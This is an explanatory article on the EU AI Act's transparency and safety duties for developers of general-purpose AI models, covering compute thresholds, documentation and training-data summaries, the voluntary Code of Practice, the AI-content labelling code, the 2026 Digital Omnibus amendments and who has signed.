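# The EU AI Act's transparency obligations and codes of practice as incentives for AI developers

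## The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The EU adopted it in June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August of that year. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* contrasts it with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that make up most of what regulators around the world have produced. Chapter V of the Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, the large models on which chatbots and coding assistants run, to document their models and publish part of that documentation. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce the dangers those models pose. Following a voluntary code of practice is one way for developers to show that they comply with these rules.

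Most of the Act sorts AI by what people use it for. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans a few practices outright, including certain kinds of social scoring. High-risk systems, such as some that police or border guards use, must meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight before they go on sale. For chatbots and deepfakes, people must be told that they are dealing with AI. All other systems carry no duties. When the Commission was preparing its proposal, these were estimated to make up 85 per cent of AI systems.

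Classifying AI by its use is difficult for a large language model, which has no single use. The same model can draft a letter or screen job applicants, depending on what someone builds around it. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024), a guide from an association of privacy professionals, attributes the separate chapter to this difficulty, since the risk depends on the context and no one category fits. Chapter V therefore regulates the model and leaves the finished product, which the Act calls an AI system, to the other chapters. A model becomes a system once someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

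The Commission's *General FAQ* on these rules also lists reasons to put duties on the model's developer in particular. Companies that build on a model need to understand its capabilities and limits to meet their own obligations. Developers usually train such models on vast amounts of data, which may include copyrighted work. And some models may be capable enough to do harm on a scale that no single product would.

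Chapter V covers how developers make and test general-purpose models. It is easy to confuse with the Act's rules on labelling chatbots and deepfakes, which are also called transparency obligations. The labelling is meant to let the public know when something comes from a machine. Those rules have their own code of practice, which more than 180 organisations had signed when the Commission published *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

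### What makes a model "general-purpose"

Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into a variety of other products, regardless of how the developer puts it on the market. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

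The Act does not quantify "significant" or "wide". Two weeks before the duties began, the Commission published an "indicative criterion" in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model meets the criterion if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language (as text or audio), or images or video from text. As the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*, the Commission considered a precise definition impossible because the Act defines these models by their capabilities, and the possible capabilities vary so much.

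Developers measure the computation used in training by counting floating-point operations, which are single pieces of arithmetic such as one multiplication. According to the Commission's FAQ, it takes roughly 10^23 of these operations to train a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a large dataset. The Commission first proposed a threshold ten times lower, at 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

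The Commission allows for exceptions to the criterion in both directions. A model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose if it is general enough, while one above it can be excluded if its abilities are too narrow. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), another law firm's summary, repeats the example of a model trained specifically to transcribe speech, which may pass 10^23 operations and produce language but does only one job. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer who ignores the threshold is relying on winning in court.

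### What makes a model one "with systemic risk"

The Act itself sets the threshold of 10^25 operations, which is a hundred times larger. Developers whose models exceed it have extra safety duties.

Article 3 defines "systemic risk" as a risk tied to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that others build on the model. The Commission's examples include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI.

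Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it finds the model equivalent in capability or impact, acting on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the number of users, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access.

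The Act uses computation as a proxy for a model's capability. Recital 111, part of the explanatory preamble, calls it "one of the relevant approximations" given the state of the art when the Act entered into force. The total includes all computation used to improve the model before deployment, including the main training run, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. This measure is practical because a developer can usually calculate the total in advance, whereas the full range of a model's capabilities may become clear only once people use it. Article 52 makes use of this by requiring the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it.

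The developer can challenge the presumption by submitting arguments, together with the notification, that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

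The definition's standard, "match or exceed the most advanced", rises with every new generation of models, while the 10^25 threshold stays fixed until someone changes it. As training runs grow, more models cross the threshold without being anywhere near the frontier. Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let developers reach the same capability with less computing. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary, but the version in force since 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10^25.

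### Providers, the AI Office and the Code

The Act uses the term "provider" for any person or body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extends the Act to providers outside the EU, including the American and Chinese companies that build most of the leading models.

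The Commission interprets "placing on the market" broadly. The term covers offering a model through a programming interface, as a download, or inside an app. It also covers a model that a company runs only internally, if the internal process is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. But a company that adapts someone else's model rarely becomes a provider. Under the guidelines, it becomes one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used for the original training, and even then it only has to document its own changes.

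Developers of open-source models get a partial exemption. Article 53 frees them from preparing technical documentation for the authorities and documentation for companies that build on the model. In return, the licence must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and the parameters, the architecture and information on usage must be public. The Commission adds that the developer may not charge for the model, and that a developer outside the EU who meets the conditions need not appoint a representative there. Open-source developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The split makes sense because anyone can inspect a model with public parameters, but the parameters do not show which books or websites it was trained on. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, whose developers have the same duties whether the model is open or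 closed.

The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Under Article 3, every reference to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission, so the two are the same in law. The Office has exclusive competence over these models, so a developer deals with one regulator instead of twenty-seven national ones.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is voluntary. Independent experts submitted it to the Commission on 10 July 2025 (CADE, *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025), and the Commission confirmed its approval on 1 August, one day before the duties began (Baker McKenzie, *General-purpose AI Obligations Under the EU AI Act Kick in*, 2025). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Providers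 that do not sign must still meet every duty in the Act and show the Commission that they have another adequate way of doing so.

### The timetable and the 2026 amendment

The rules for general-purpose models arrived in stages, which the Commission sets out on its page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties apply to models that come onto the EU market from this date |
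| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

For a year, developers had duties that the Commission had no power to enforce. The AI Office would also treat signatories as acting in good faith if they had not carried out all their commitments immediately. The year is useful for judging the rules because it shows how developers behave when they can't yet be fined for breaking them, though they all knew when fines would start. The long grace period for older models matters less than its length suggests, because developers replace their models quickly and many of those from before August 2025 will be out of use by the deadline.

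The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, took effect six days before the enforcement date. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), describes it as the first formal set of amendments to the Act. The Omnibus, officially the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mainly delayed existing deadlines. The rules for high-risk systems in listed areas, such as employment and law enforcement, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Companies whose generative systems were on the market before August 2026 got four more months, until 2 December 2026, to add machine-readable marks to the systems' output.

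These changes left the core of Chapter V unchanged, including the definitions, the 10^25 presumption, the duties, the fine ceiling and the 2027 deadline. The Omnibus justifies the delay for high-risk systems on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were late. That argument would have been hard to make for general-purpose models, because the Code, the guidelines and a central regulator were already in place.

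Some minor provisions also changed. The Commission can no longer approve codes of practice through a formal implementing act, and must now publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate. The AI Office now has exclusive supervision, with some exceptions, of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Act also now requires that the Office have adequate resources, "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the amount is still set through the budget process.

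### The fine, and what it can buy

Article 101 caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the cap once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with €10 billion in sales could be fined up to €300 million. For a start-up with €50 million in sales, the cap is still €15 million, or 30 per cent of its sales, although the Act requires every fine to be proportionate. For somewhat larger firms, the "small mid-caps", the Omnibus capped certain other fines under the Act at the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount, but it did not extend that relief to Article 101.

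The Commission can fine a provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The grounds include breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a formal request for information, giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply, and refusing access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate. When setting the amount, the Commission must take into account any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. The AI Office can also require a provider to reduce a risk or ask it to withdraw a model from the market, but it has said it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers.

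Fines this large give a developer good reason to keep its paperwork in order, but they may not affect the model itself. For most general-purpose models, Chapter V consists largely of disclosure duties, which require a developer to report information, whatever it shows. A developer that tests its model badly but describes the testing accurately has done much of what these duties require, though it must also have a copyright policy. Conduct duties, such as evaluating a model or reducing a risk, apply mainly to models with systemic risk, and much of the practical detail is in a voluntary code. Developers that sign may be promising only what they already do, in which case the Code has no additional effect on their conduct. It remains an open question whether disclosing practices or promising to follow a code changes what developers do.

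## What developers must disclose, and to whom

Whether a disclosure puts any pressure on a developer depends on who reads it. A regulator can order changes, a customer can buy a different model, and a publisher that finds its website among the training sources can go to court, but each of them has to see the relevant document first. Going by Article 50 and by the text of Article 53 that the European Commission publishes, the Act's transparency duties have four audiences:

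- The AI Office gets "the technical documentation of the model", but only "upon request" (Article 53(1)(a)). National authorities can obtain it through the Office.
- Companies that build products on the model get documentation that should give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of it (Article 53(1)(b)).
- The public gets "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training" (Article 53(1)(d)).
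- People who talk to a chatbot or come across certain AI-generated content are entitled to know that a machine produced it (Article 50).

Article 53(1)(c) requires developers to have a policy for complying with copyright law, but does not name anyone who should receive it.

### The AI Office

Annex XI sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation. Its first section, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, applies to all general-purpose models apart from the exempt open-source ones. The developer must describe the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters and licence. It must also explain its main design choices, where the training data came from, how it filtered the data, how much computation the training took, and how much energy the model uses.

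The Code turns this list into a questionnaire. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025), signatories can fill in the questionnaire or use their own format, but they must have documented everything the questionnaire covers by the time the model goes on the market. They must also keep old versions until ten years after that date. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* recommends a length for most of the written answers, from 20 words on the architecture to 400 on the training process, for a total of about 3,000 words. Most of the other fields take a tick, a link or a number.

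Three columns beside each field of the Form show who should receive the answer. The AI Office generally gets the most precise figures. The public gets none of the Form, but the public training-data summary includes some of the same information.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges | Nothing |
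| Computation used in training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing | Nothing |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing beyond the public summary | One of three ranges per type of data |
| Reasons for design choices | About 200 words | About 200 words | Nothing | Nothing |
| Cleaning and filtering of data | About 300 words | About 300 words | About 300 words | Only opt-outs and illegal content |
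| Energy used in training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing | Nothing |

The AI Office receives the completed Form only on request. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request and ask only for items that are "strictly necessary" for its tasks at that time. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, more than a year after the duty to document began. Article 78 obliges whoever receives the information to protect trade secrets and keep it confidential, so a request does not lead to publication. The Code only encourages signatories to consider making some of the documentation public.

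The Form also has no field for test results. Article 53(1)(a) mentions the results of the model's evaluation, but the first section of Annex XI leaves them out, and the Form follows the annex. The annex's second section, which applies only to models with systemic risk, requires developers to describe their evaluation strategies and results, any adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and how the software components fit together. Signatories cover these items under the Code's safety chapter rather than in the Form. For an ordinary model, an official could learn from the completed Form how the developer trained it and how much electricity that took, but not how it performed in tests.

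### Companies that build on the model

Recruitment is one of the Act's high-risk uses, so a company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model has obligations of its own and needs to know what the model does badly. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information the company gets: the intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the architecture and number of parameters, the licence, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the tools needed to integrate the model, and information about the training data.

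Signatories provide this without waiting for a request. They also publish a contact address. If a company needs more information to understand the model or meet its own obligations, signatories have 14 days to supply it, barring exceptional circumstances. Trade secrets remain protected here too. On model size, the Code gives companies slightly less detail than the annex. Annex XII lists the "number of parameters", while the Form gives only a range, the highest of which is "more than a trillion".

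This duty is meant to give companies a good understanding of the model's limitations, but the minimum content in Annex XII does not include error rates, evaluation results or known weaknesses. A company that wants this information has to know what to ask for. This affects developers' incentives, because commercial customers can only switch to another developer for reasons they know about.

### The public

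The training-data summary is the only document under Article 53 that everyone can read. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), it should mainly help people exercise their rights, especially copyright holders and people whose personal data a developer has used. The notice also mentions benefits to researchers, to companies that want to check how diverse the data is, and to competition between developers.

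The developer must publish the summary on its website by the time the model goes on the market, and include the summary wherever it distributes the model. If the developer later trains the model on more data, it updates the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning, but does not have to cover material the model only looks up while answering a question.

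In the first of the template's three parts, general information, the developer names itself, the model, and any other general-purpose model it modified to make this one. It then describes the types of content and the languages in the training data, gives the date of the most recent data, and ticks a size range for each type of data. For text, the ranges are less than 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. One model in the middle range could therefore have been trained on ten thousand times as much text as another.

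The second part lists the sources. How much detail the developer must give depends largely on how secret the source is.

Developers must give the most detail about free public datasets. They must name and link to each "large" one, meaning any that makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public datasets they used for that type of data. They can describe the rest in general terms. For a developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text, the cutoff is 300 billion tokens. A collection of 200,000 books of 100,000 words each is roughly 27 billion tokens, so the developer could leave it unnamed, even though an author might be looking for it.

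Developers have to disclose the least about licensed data. They state whether they have licensing agreements with rightsholders and whether these cover text, images, audio or video. The Commission reasons that the rightsholders are parties to these agreements and already know about them. But an author whose publisher signed one may not know about it, and neither may another publisher trying to work out what its own archive is worth. Developers name private datasets from other third parties only if the public already knows that they used them.

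For web pages it collected itself, the developer names its crawlers (the programs that download pages) and describes their purposes, when they ran and what kinds of websites they visited. It also describes their behaviour, such as whether they respect paywalls and robots.txt, a file in which a website lists what crawlers should leave alone. It then lists the top 10 per cent of the domain names it collected from, ranked by how much content it took. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 names, whichever is lower.

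A list of the top tenth of domains probably covers most of the content, since a few large sites hold much of the text on the web, but it will usually omit small sites. The Commission recommends that developers tell the owners of those sites, on request, whether their content was used, but developers can refuse. The list also omits pages the developer got from someone else's archive. A developer that trained on Common Crawl, a free collection of web pages, names the archive, and anyone who wants to know which sites are in it has to search it themselves.

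Developers must also say whether they trained on conversations with their AI models or on data from their other services, and describe those services. If they trained on the output of another AI model, they must name that model if it is on the market, or describe it if it is not. Sources that fit no other category, such as books they scanned or answers they paid people to write, need only a narrative description.

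The third part covers only two aspects of data processing: how the developer honours copyright holders' opt-outs and, in general terms, how it keeps out illegal content such as child sexual abuse material. The template expressly excludes how the developer selects data to make the model more capable, which is probably what competitors would most like to know.

The Commission describes these requirements as a balance between the public's interest and trade secrets. Developers do not have to reveal the exact mix of sources or list individual works. The AI Office may check whether a developer filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether the developer trained on a particular book. Developers of models released before August 2025 can leave gaps if finding the information would take disproportionate effort, provided they explain why.

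Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that such rules will not make companies accountable while the practices, standards and rationales behind their systems stay hidden. The objection fits the Commission's approach, which requires developers to explain how they selected their data and why they made their design choices, but in documentation for the authorities, not the public. The objection is less convincing for copyright holders, who mostly want to know whether a developer used their work. The cutoffs for datasets and domains can prevent them from finding out.

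### People who meet AI output

Article 50 applies to finished AI systems. A company that only develops models has no duties under it, but most leading developers also run a chatbot or image generator. The article, reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, divides its duties between a system's provider and its "deployer", an organisation or professional that uses the system.

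Providers must design their systems so that people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system", unless that is obvious. They must also mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that they are AI-generated. Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them, and must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

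The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that people must be able to perceive a deepfake label without special tools, so a deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden, machine-readable mark. The Commission also exempts some output from marking, including source code.

These duties have their own voluntary code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content. Six independent experts led the drafting, which began in September 2025 and involved more than 187 participants, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission published the final text on 10 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since judged it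 adequate. One section is for providers and the other for deployers. According to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*, the wording shows how binding each measure is: signatories "will" carry out the mandatory ones, are "encouraged" to follow the recommended ones and "may" adopt the optional ones.

Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) describes the code's premise that no single marking technique is good enough yet. Signatories therefore combine at least two where necessary, and offer tools that let users, researchers and journalists check whether something came from AI. The main techniques are metadata attached to a file and an imperceptible watermark. But Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) notes that free-form text cannot carry metadata, and that text under 200 tokens needs no watermark.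 A short chatbot answer may therefore have no mark once someone has copied it elsewhere. Signatories can also choose to store a compact fingerprint of each output for later comparison, and to log everything the system generates.

The European Commission (2026) reports that 266 organisations had signed the code by 18 November 2026. Of these, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 signed the section for deployers, with some signing both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The deployers are far more varied, and include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and several Greek news sites. Organisations that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply, and may receive more requests for information.

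Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI and deployers to label deepfakes. Providers of generative systems already on the market had an extension until 2 December, but only for marking their output. Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that providers who still don't mark their output now risk fines. The maximum fine is the same as for developers of general-purpose models. National authorities handle most enforcement, but the AI Office is responsible when the same company provides both the system and its underlying model.

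There is some early evidence on whether the marking rules changed what developers do. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) presents the company's signature as a continuation of existing work, including its SynthID watermark, so signing may have changed little at Google. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026), however, reports that Anthropic set out how it would mark Claude's text just as the duty took effect. The timing suggests that the law influenced Anthropic's decision.

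### Disclosure duties and conduct duties

A developer can satisfy a disclosure duty by reporting bad facts accurately, whereas a conduct duty requires it to change them.

By this test, the technical documentation, the information for companies and the training-data summary are all disclosure duties. On the Form, for instance, developers are asked to describe their methods for dealing with bias in the training data, "if any", so "none" is a complete answer from a developer that has none. Marking AI output takes engineering as well as paperwork, but it is also a disclosure duty, because a video with the right marks and labels complies with Article 50 however misleading it is.

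The copyright policy is harder to classify. Article 53(1)(c) requires developers to "put in place a policy" to comply with EU copyright law, and in particular "to identify and comply with" reservations of rights, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". Rightsholders use these reservations to opt their work out of an EU copyright exception for text and data mining. The requirement is better read as a duty to write and follow a policy than as a duty only to write one. It would be odd to say that a developer had "put in place" a policy that its crawlers ignore, and identifying opt-outs requires software as well as a document.

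It is less clear how much the duty adds, since copyright law already binds developers. The new parts are that developers must set up a process and that a regulator can fine those who don't. Developers must describe their opt-out measures in the training-data summary, but they don't have to publish a summary of the policy itself. Uuk reports that signatories of the Code's copyright chapter also commit to publishing information that lets rightsholders learn which crawlers they use and how these handle robots.txt. Publishers need this information to block the crawlers.

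Article 55, which applies only to models with systemic risk, imposes both disclosure and conduct duties. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists risk assessment, risk mitigation and incident reporting. Reporting a serious incident is a disclosure duty. Mitigation is the clearest conduct duty in Chapter V, because a developer that accurately reports a serious risk but does nothing to reduce it has broken the rule. However, the Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Under the Code, developers propose that level themselves in their safety frameworks.

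The duty to evaluate a model falls somewhere in between. The developer must actually run tests, because truthfully reporting that it ran none would not comply. But a worrying result does not itself breach the duty, and it becomes a problem for the developer only if it triggers the duty to mitigate or someone else finds out.

### An example

Quillon is an invented company in Lisbon, too large to count as a medium-sized enterprise. It trains a language model, Q1, with 4 × 10^25 operations, which puts it above the threshold for systemic risk. Quillon keeps the parameters secret, sells access to other companies and runs its own chatbot. It has signed both codes. Half of Q1's 12 trillion tokens of training text come from Quillon's own crawl of two million domains. Most of the rest come from the archives of three newspaper groups, conversations with Quillon's previous chatbot, and text generated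 by an unreleased model.

| What Quillon owes | Reader | What an outsider can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that Q1 meets the 10^25 threshold | Commission | That Q1 is on the public list of models with systemic risk |
| Technical documentation (Annex XI, first section) | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Nothing |
| Evaluation results and adversarial testing (Annex XI, second section) | AI Office, on request | Nothing |
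| Safety framework and model report, under the Code | AI Office | A summary, in some cases |
| Reports of serious incidents | AI Office | Nothing |
| Information for companies (Annex XII) | Companies building on Q1 | Nothing, short of becoming a customer |
| Copyright policy | None named in Article 53 | How Quillon handles opt-outs, from the training-data summary |
| Training-data summary | Everyone | The main sources, in outline |
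| Chatbot notice and marks in the output | Users, and anyone who checks the output | That a machine produced it |

Quillon can publish more than the required minimum, but suppose it doesn't. A newspaper publisher sees 200,000 domain names in the training-data summary. If its own site is listed, it knows that Quillon trained on something from the site, but not which articles. If the site ranks 300,000th, it isn't listed, and Quillon can decline to answer when the publisher asks. The publisher can also see that Quillon has licensed text, but not from whom, how much or at what price. The summary gives the size of the training data as "more than 10 trillion tokens" and doesn't show that half of the data came from the crawl.

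The summary is more useful to a user of the old chatbot. It must state that Quillon trained on conversations with its models, which the user may not have known.

A safety researcher learns the least. The summary has no field for the number of parameters, the computation used or any test result. The researcher can infer from the Commission's list that Q1 probably took more than 10^25 operations to train, but the Commission can also designate models trained with less. If Quillon's tests had found that Q1 could help someone carry out a cyberattack, the company would have to document the finding for the AI Office and reduce the risk, but Article 53 would not require it to tell the public.

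## How the voluntary code relates to the binding duties

Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act bind every provider of the models they cover, whether or not it signs the Code of Practice. A provider that doesn't sign must still give the AI Office its technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data. Signing affects only how a provider shows that it complies and how the Commission is likely to treat it.

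In the European Commission's published text, Article 53(4) lets providers "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one gets "the presumption of conformity" to the extent that the standard covers the duty. A provider that follows neither must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Article 55(2), included in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), repeats these rules for the extra duties on models with systemic risk.

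The provision on alternative means of compliance is loosely worded. It covers providers who do not adhere to an approved code "or do not comply with a European harmonised standard". No such standard exists for general-purpose models, so a literal reading would apply the provision to every signatory as well. The Commission asks only non-signatories to show alternative means, which is surely what the legislators meant.

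The Commission also considers a provider's commitments under a code when it sets a fine, but Article 101(1), as the European Commission reproduces it, does not specify whether they should lower or raise the amount. The Commission treats commitments that a provider has carried out as a possible reason for a lower fine. A provider that ignored its commitments is unlikely to receive the same treatment, and the article's wording would allow the Commission to treat that failure as a reason for a higher fine.

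### No presumption of conformity

Following the Code does not give providers a presumption of conformity, which Article 53(4) grants only for harmonised standards. Recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since confirmed this, stating that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Accounts of the Code often overstate its effect, as the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* does when it says that EU regulators "will assume" that providers following the Code meet the Act's requirements.

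When following a standard creates a presumption of conformity, the authority has to show that a provider broke the law despite following it. The Code creates no such presumption, so the Commission considers whether a provider followed it alongside other evidence. Suppose Quillon describes its data filtering in 300 words, as the Model Documentation Form recommends, and an official thinks this is too little detail for Annex XI. If the Form were a harmonised standard, the Commission would have to prove that the description fell short of the Act. Because the Form is part of a code, the Commission can ask for more, and Quillon has to explain why its answer is enough.

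In practice, a signatory that keeps its commitments under the Code is fairly safe from fines. The Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent infringement, and it has published its judgement that the Code is adequate. It would struggle to show that a company was negligent in doing exactly what it had called adequate. But the signatory can't refuse to answer further questions, and the Court of Justice could still decide that the Code requires less than the Act does.

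### Standards, guidelines, codes of conduct and sandboxes

The Act provides for several other instruments that are easy to confuse with the Code.

| Instrument | Purpose | What a company gets by following it |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice (Article 56) | Spells out how to meet the duties for general-purpose models | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance |
| Harmonised standard (Article 40) | Turns the Act's requirements into technical specifications | A presumption of conformity |
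| Commission guidelines | Set out the Commission's interpretation of the Act | A good idea of how the Commission will enforce the rules |
| Code of conduct (Article 95) | Extends rules for high-risk AI systems to other systems, voluntarily | No help with a legal duty, because none applies |
| Regulatory sandbox (Article 57) | Lets a company test an AI system under supervision before selling it | Freedom from administrative fines under the Act |

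The guidelines of July 2025 and the Code were published within days of each other. The European Commission explains that the guidelines set out who has duties, while the Code describes how to carry them out. Developers do not sign the guidelines, and the Commission applies them to every developer.

Codes of conduct are easily confused with the Code of Practice. Under *Article 95* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the AI Office and the member states encourage companies to apply some or all of the high-risk requirements to AI systems that are not high-risk. A company that abandons a code of conduct breaks no duty under the Act, whereas a signatory that abandons the Code of Practice still has to meet Articles 53 and 55.

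The Act's provisions on codes of practice contain no safe harbour, meaning a rule that protects anyone who meets certain conditions from penalties, although some people describe the Code as one. The Act does contain a safe harbour for sandboxes. Article 57(12) rules out administrative fines for companies that keep to their testing plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith, although they remain liable for any damage they cause to others.

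### The adequacy assessment and "general validity"

Providers can rely on the Code because the Commission and the AI Board have both found it adequate. According to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert, the Commission noted in its opinion that the Code would remain subject to monitoring and possible changes. In the Commission's view, a provider that did everything in the Code would meet its duties, but these assessments cover only the text, not whether any particular signatory follows it.

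The original Act also gave the Commission the stronger power to approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union" through an implementing act, a formal decision that needs a committee procedure with the member states. The legislators never defined that phrase. On one reading, approval would have made the code the only accepted way to show compliance, even for non-signatories.

The Commission never used its power to formally approve the Code before the Omnibus removed that power. Recital 41 justifies the removal on the grounds that formal approval is "not strictly necessary", because codes have so little legal effect.

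The deletion left a loose end, because Article 53(4) still refers to an "approved" code although the approval procedure has gone. The recital resolves this by stating that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate". (For models with systemic risk it cites Article 54(2), evidently a slip for Article 55(2).)

Under Article 56(9), which appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56*, the Commission could write binding "common rules" for all developers if no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office judged the code inadequate. This gave developers a reason to take part in the drafting, since rules written without them might have been stricter. The Commission must keep evaluating the Code, so it could arguably still impose common rules if it found the Code inadequate.

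### What signing buys and what it costs

The main benefit of signing the Code is knowing what officials will check. In its FAQ on signing, the European Commission promises to focus enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code. The Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) also offers signatories "greater predictability and reduced administrative burden". Through a Taskforce chaired by the AI Office, signatories can discuss how to apply the Code consistently, which gives them some influence over how its vaguer passages are interpreted.

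Companies that don't sign the Code have more to explain to the AI Office. They must report their measures and show how these satisfy the Act, "for instance by carrying out a gap analysis" that compares them with the Code. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the Office knows less about what they do. A non-signatory that follows the Commission's suggestion of a gap analysis is still measured against the Code, since it has to identify and defend each difference in its own practice. Some companies may therefore find it less work to sign.

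The AI Office's leniency towards new signatories helped most in the first year. The Office justified it by pointing out that the Code had only just come out, so a company that signs now has a weaker case for leniency. The FAQ gives the example of cybersecurity, where a company may need time to put the measures in place.

The Act guarantees none of these benefits except the one on fines. The others depend on how the Commission has said it intends to use its discretion, and it can change its mind.

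In exchange, signatories accept obligations more specific than those in the law. For instance, the 14-day deadline for answering customers' questions comes from the Code, not Article 53. Signatories with the most capable models also send the AI Office their safety frameworks and model reports without waiting for a request. Officials can check compliance with these commitments more easily than with a requirement like "good understanding".

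A signatory can withdraw from the Code at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and if it updates the Code, it has to invite signatories to sign the new version. This limits how far the Office can tighten the Code, because a developer would have good reason not to sign a version that was more burdensome than the extra scrutiny non-signatories face.

### Who has signed

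The first list, on 1 August 2025, had about 26 companies, as Kroet (2025) reported. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories of the whole Code:

- Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, the large American signatories
- Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere and Mistral AI, which are smaller but well-known model developers
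- AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER

The same page lists xAI separately, as a signatory of the Safety and Security chapter only.

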